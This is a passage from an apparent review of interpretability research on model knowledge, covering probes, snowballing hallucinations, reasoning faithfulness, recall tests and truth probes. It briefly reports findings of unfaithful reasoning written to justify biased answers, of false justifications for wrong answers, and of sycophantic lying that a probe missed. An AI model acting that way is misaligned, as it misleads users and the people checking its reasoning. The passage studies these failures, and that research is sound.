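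Comparing two replies to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. Among 73 pairs with one correct and one incorrect reply, the probe gave the correct reply a higher score 74% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the first 48 tokens did about as well, at 75%, so the test does not show that the model had any information about its errors beyond what was in the visible text.

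The probe may mainly detect that a model is about to answer too soon. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect reply stated its answer first in 78%. The probe picked the correct reply in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, it picked the correct reply in 53% of pairs, which is not clearly better than chance. The same test on a related version of the model was also inconclusive.

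### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Earlier chat models often gave their answer before any reasoning. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. Only 16.6% of GPT-4's answers and 39.9% of ChatGPT's were correct.

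The models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked each model about its false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing because the first error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

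"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" explains the first error by the limits of a single forward pass. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token. Checking whether a large number is prime, or following a chain of flights, can take more steps than one pass allows. A model that must begin with "Yes" or "No" then has to answer before it can work through them.

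But the accuracy figures exaggerate the problem. The correct answer was "yes" for every prime number and "no" for every other question, so a model that habitually gave the opposite answer would score close to zero even if it could work out the correct one. Similarly, the follow-up checks covered only false claims, so a model that tended to reject claims in general would seem good at recognizing its own mistakes.

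Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions removed most of the errors. Both models then got all the senator questions right, at least 90% of the prime number questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. A first-token test of the original questions would have recorded the models' answers almost exactly but greatly understated what they could work out.

Reasoning models now usually begin with some other word. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The three models began most of their reasoning on GSM8K with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". These words contain no information about the answer, but they affect how long the model reasons.

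To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues changed only the first token of reasoning that the models had already begun and kept the next 199 tokens the same. In the smallest model, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. In the reverse experiment, changing a short opening to "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 tokens to 510, and accuracy from 74.1% to 75.4%.

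The first token in these models therefore strongly affects the length of the reasoning but, unlike in GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, has little effect on whether the answer is correct. Reasoning models may still make errors by answering too soon, though. In Kirin's logic puzzles, wrong replies from Ouro-RLTT, another reasoning model, usually stated an answer earlier than its correct ones.

### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

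Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that determines the answer. If a preference settles early, the later text did not change it but could still have mattered. Checking a sum, for example, usually doesn't change the result, but it would if there were a mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their result does not prove the later text unfaithful or irrelevant. Testing that would require changing the text after the commitment time and seeing whether the answer changes.

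An answer that settles late can be good evidence that the written steps matter. In Xu and colleagues' counting task, the models performed close to chance without reasoning, and the probe could not decode the answer until the model had written the count for the last digit, so the answer almost certainly depended on the written count. This means only that the model needed at least some of the reasoning, not that every sentence in it was accurate.

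An explanation written after an answer cannot have produced that answer. The explanation could still describe the real reason for the answer, but the false factors GPT-4 gave probably did not, since GPT-4 rejected most of them when asked about them separately.

Reasoning that comes before the answer can be unfaithful too. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Turpin and others biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. This is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning than an early commitment time, because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer and could check whether the explanation mentioned it.

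Liu and colleagues found that removing most of a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by only a few points, which suggests that models often write more reasoning there than they need. But unnecessary reasoning can still be faithful. If a model repeats a correct calculation three times, the text may still describe how the model reached its answer.

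## The same fact tested in several ways

A model that gets a factual question wrong may still answer correctly when asked about the same fact in another way. Supplying the first token of the answer can show this. Researchers have also changed the direction of the question, the text before it and the number of other questions in the same prompt.

### Encoding, recall and recognition

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten questions about each. They call the result WikiProfile. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The questions test three abilities:

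- Encoding means that a model can reproduce the fact in a setting like its training data. The model reads the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name, then either continues the text or answers a question about the bassist.
- Recall means that it can answer without that text. Two questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions name him and ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.
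- Recognition means that it can pick the answer from four options. The four recall questions return in multiple-choice form.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without written reasoning. Each model wrote eight replies to every question at temperature 1, about 4.5 million in all, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. The grade for a question q leaves out replies that the grader could not call right or wrong:

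g(q) = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, which it must do without reasoning. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. These are some of the results, in percent of facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known |
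|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, encode nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they fail to recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the factual accuracy of such models.

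With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly, and GPT-5 recovered 64%. The models recovered only about one in six of the facts they had not encoded. Because each question needs only one fact, the researchers argue that reasoning mostly helps a model reach something it has stored. However, the recovery figures leave out some facts that a model knew without reasoning but got wrong with it, and the table still counts these as recalled directly.

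Models had more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones, except when they could choose from a list of answers. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83.0% and both reverse questions for 74.0%. With four options to choose from, it passed the direct questions for 86.0% and the reverse questions for 90.7%. Earlier work called this difficulty the "reversal curse" and often took it to mean that models learn facts in only one direction. The multiple-choice results suggest that the link exists in both directions but that models have trouble using it in reverse.

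However, multiple choice is not simply an easier version of the same test. GPT-4.1 wrote the right answer to 85.9% of the direct questions and picked it from the options for 85.1%. The wrong options were designed to be plausible, and they differed between the direct and reverse questions, so they may explain part of the contrast.

### How much depends on the pass mark

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four recall questions correctly. This difference alone produces a gap between the two rates. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one encoding task for 99% of facts but all four recall questions for only 66%. About a third of the facts would then look like recall failures, even though all six tasks were equally hard.

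GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts under the full rule, compared with 83.0% on the direct questions alone. Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while real knowledge should not depend on how someone asks.

The encoding tasks also give the model more context. In the example, the text before the answer names the band's other three members and its home city, which may narrow the choice of bassist, as supplying the first token does. The researchers tried to select only answers that a model could not guess from the text, but the extra context still makes encoding the easier test.

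Luck is less of a problem, because the criterion is a majority of replies and not a single hit. If a model guesses correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n tries is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each guess independently has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 34% for eight guesses and almost 100% for a thousand. The chance that more than half of eight guesses are correct is about 1 in 65,000.

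When the researchers counted a fact as encoded if even one reply was correct, the share of facts that Gemma 3 1B neither encoded nor knew fell from 85.2% to 76.0%, while GPT-5's share fell only from 4.0% to about 2%. When they instead required every gradable reply to be correct, GPT-5 still encoded about 91% of the facts but directly recalled only 47.2%.

A majority rule can't exclude a guess that a model makes every time, such as a typical surname for a person's nationality. The reverse questions help because a guessing habit that happens to produce the right bassist is unlikely to also produce the right band.

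### Ranking complete answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid depending on the one answer that a model happens to write. They collect many candidate answers, score each one, and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

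A K of 1 means perfect knowledge. K depends on the scoring method, and the study compares two kinds. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. They include the sequence probability, with or without averaging over tokens, and P(True), the probability of "True" when the model judges a given answer. The internal score comes from a probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the complete answer. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

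They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1, and the researchers added the gold answer if it was missing. One question asks which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which misled Gemma:

| Candidate | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
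|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma has little knowledge of this fact when measured by sequence probability, but perfect knowledge when measured by the probe. The probe ranks the answers well, but it gives all of them, even "Volvo Buses", less than a 50% chance of being correct. The two correct answers are also the only ones that repeat a word from the question, so a rule that favored such answers would score 8/8 without any knowledge of buses.

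Across the three models, the probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Training may explain some of the gap, since the probe learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds and the external scores did not. P(True) was the best external score throughout. It is computed from one token, but the prompt contains the complete answer, so prefix ambiguity does not affect it.

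The thousand samples also show that a single correct answer can be weak evidence of knowledge. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, while at least one of the thousand samples was right on 44.3%, so a tester who accepted a single success would double the estimate of what the models know. When the probe chose among the samples, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. For about a fifth of the questions, it chose a wrong answer even though a correct one was available. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct samples were guesses.

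In the opposite and more surprising case, which covered 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries. Chance explains some of this, since a random ranking against 20 wrong candidates would put the gold answer first about 5% of the time. But many of these questions probably had more than 20 wrong candidates, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

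Calderon and colleagues interpret such results differently, suggesting that the model could still produce the knowledge if the prompt were closer to the training text. The two studies used different models and facts, so neither tests this interpretation directly.

### Asked alone and in a longer request

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested whether models answer a factual question differently when it is asked along with others. The test used five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. Sixteen Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question alone and then all five in a single request, using greedy decoding.

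In nearly every model, accuracy was higher when the questions were asked alone. The two verdicts on a fact, correct or incorrect, agreed 73% to 78% of the time. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, as when a model dated a war of 264–241 BCE to 264–243 BCE in one reply and 264–241 AD in the other. The answers themselves must therefore differ on more than the roughly one quarter of facts where the verdicts differ.

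Grading errors have the opposite effect, making the difference look larger. The automatic grader agreed with a human on 92.0% of short replies and 94.8% of long ones. If all the disagreements were independent mistakes by the grader, they would turn a true difference of 17% into an apparent one of 25%.

Accuracy in the long replies also fell with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of handling several requests at once. But a language model wrote the five questions in order from each article, and later ones may have been harder. Shuffling the questions would separate the two explanations. So would comparing accuracy by position when the same questions are asked separately, but the main results do not include that comparison.

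They also report momentum, with the chance of a correct answer rising to 57% after four correct answers in a row and falling to 24% after three wrong ones. Differences in difficulty between topics can produce this pattern even if no answer influences the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right on half the topics and 20% on the other half. After four correct answers, it is probably on an easy topic, so its chance of getting the next question right is about 60%. After three wrong answers, that chance is 24%.

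This study traced every token of the answers, unlike most of the layer-by-layer research. In four small Qwen models, the researchers switched off components one at a time and recorded which ones each answer token depended on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the components behind the short and long replies was 0.316 when both replies were correct and 0.272 when only one was. The difference is small, and some of it may arise because a correct and an incorrect reply contain different words.

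### Probes for true and false statements

Another group of studies asks whether a model's hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones. In the usual design, the model reads complete statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and researchers record the hidden state h at the last token, often the full stop. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe it, a method by Marks and Tegmark separates the two groups by the difference between their averages:

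θ = average h of true statements − average h of false statements

score = h · θ + b

A high score places a statement towards the true side. The model has already processed the whole claim, so the probe does not depend on how the answer begins. Such probes often work very well on simple statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, report an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B on one set.

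A free reply has no obvious place to put the probe, because the answer may be followed by other text. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared positions in replies from Mistral and Llama models. They call a token an exact answer token if changing it would change whether the answer is correct, as with "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers in two instruction-tuned models:

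| Position of the probe | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The probe worked better at the last exact answer token than at the first. Snel and Oh found entropy most informative at the first token of a false passage, but a probe at the end of a name can draw on the whole name. The probe's score at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, probably reflects how likely the model is to answer it correctly.

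Orgad and colleagues also had Mistral answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one. The researchers selected these groups by how often the model was wrong, so its usual answer was bound to do badly in them. The gain still shows that the probe often chose the rarer, correct answer.

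### From short answers to long ones

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested most directly whether probes carry over in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had models write long replies full of names, dates and citations, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each item as supported or not. Their probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so a test of the item's first token would miss the error.

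On long replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on short TriviaQA answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than one trained on long replies. Adding more short training examples did not close the gap. On short answers, a probe trained on long replies came within 0.05 of the short-answer probe. The ability to spot errors in quiz answers therefore only partly carries over to long replies.

A simple probe trained on both kinds of text scored 0.85 on long replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 on those from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for entropy. The best version, which also adjusted the model slightly, caught only about 70% of the false items when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Errors in the labels also limit these figures. In a test with planted errors, the labelling method found 81% of them and flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

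Probes also worked on text that the probed model had not written. The AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a model read another model's reply instead of its own. The probe may therefore reflect how plausible the claim looks to any well-informed reader, since a high error score does not depend on information that only the writer had.

Results on other kinds of transfer are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between sets of factual questions, but seldom beat output probabilities when the new task required a different skill.

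In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B also worked on one another's types, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a narrow probe's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a general signal.

### Three explanations for a wrong answer

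Suppose the correct first token has a probability of 0.05 and the model writes a wrong answer. That number is compatible with three different explanations, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What else could produce that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | It fails in every form tried, including after the original text | No one has found the right prompt |
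| The model has the fact but does not produce it | It answers correctly in another setting, or ranks the correct answer above all the wrong ones | The setting gives the answer away, or the ranking relies on superficial cues |
| The model produces an answer that it scores as false | A probe gives the written answer a low score, or the model rejects it when asked | The score reflects a hard question or general doubt |

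More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but the last does not imply the one before it because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. A model might score "BMW" as false and have no better candidate.

A model can also score its own answer as false by one measure and true by another. Gemma's most probable answer to the Volvo question was "BMW", which scored 0.024 on the probe and 0.941 on P(True). Calling this lying would require evidence that the probe's score represents the model's view and that the model wrote "BMW" despite that view. A probe trained on the researchers' labels doesn't show either.

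Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe with only two outcomes must classify every statement as true or false, even one about a place the model has never encountered. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have no information about Bissau. They therefore trained probes with a third outcome, "neither", using invented statements such as one that places the city of Staakess in Marbate. They also considered every token instead of assuming that the last one holds the signal. In 16 models, they found a distinct signal for "neither" and showed that truth and falsehood were not simply opposite ends of one scale. Researchers can use such a probe to begin to distinguish statements a model has no information about from those it treats as false.

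### Whether knowledge is more than passing a test

A sceptic can reply that "knowledge" in all this work only means success on a chosen test. GPT-5 knows 95% of the WikiProfile facts if reproducing them in context is enough, 62% if it must answer in both directions without reasoning, and 47% if it must never be wrong. On this view, no further discovery could show which figure is right. Gekhman and colleagues partly agree, since they define knowledge only relative to a scoring method and note that the field has no settled definition.

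Experiments with altered text support the sceptic. Haller and colleagues added typing errors to true and false statements, translated them, or put them in Yoda's word order. They trained new probes on each altered set, so the probes could adapt. The more improbable the altered text was to the model, the worse the probes separated true from false, even for questions the model answered correctly in the ordinary test. The researchers conclude that the stored knowledge itself is shallow. But an unfamiliar format could also stop a model from using a fact it stores well, as when Zheng and colleagues split questions into unusual tokens.

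Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, but they used naturally worded questions and did not test damaged text. They also compared overall success rates, which can be equal even when a model gets different facts right on each test, as with Mistral's letter scores and written answers.

The sceptic can also explain the link between encoding and recovery without any stored-but-inaccessible facts. If some facts are easier than others, the ones that pass the encoding task will also be the ones the model can recover by reasoning. The results for rare facts don't require stored-but-inaccessible facts either. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of facts from the most viewed pages and 90.7% from the least viewed, and it recalled 77.8% and 52.9% of those it encoded. In percentage points, the gap is much larger for recall, but encoding rates near 100% leave little room for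 a gap. The odds of success for the most viewed pages are about 6 times those for the least viewed in encoding, and about 3 times in recall.

A single scale of difficulty doesn't easily explain the results on reverse questions. GPT-5 did worse on them than on forward questions when it had to produce the answer, but better when it could choose from a list of options. The sceptic would have to argue that the wrong options were easier to rule out in the reverse questions, which researchers could check by using the same set of names as options in both directions.
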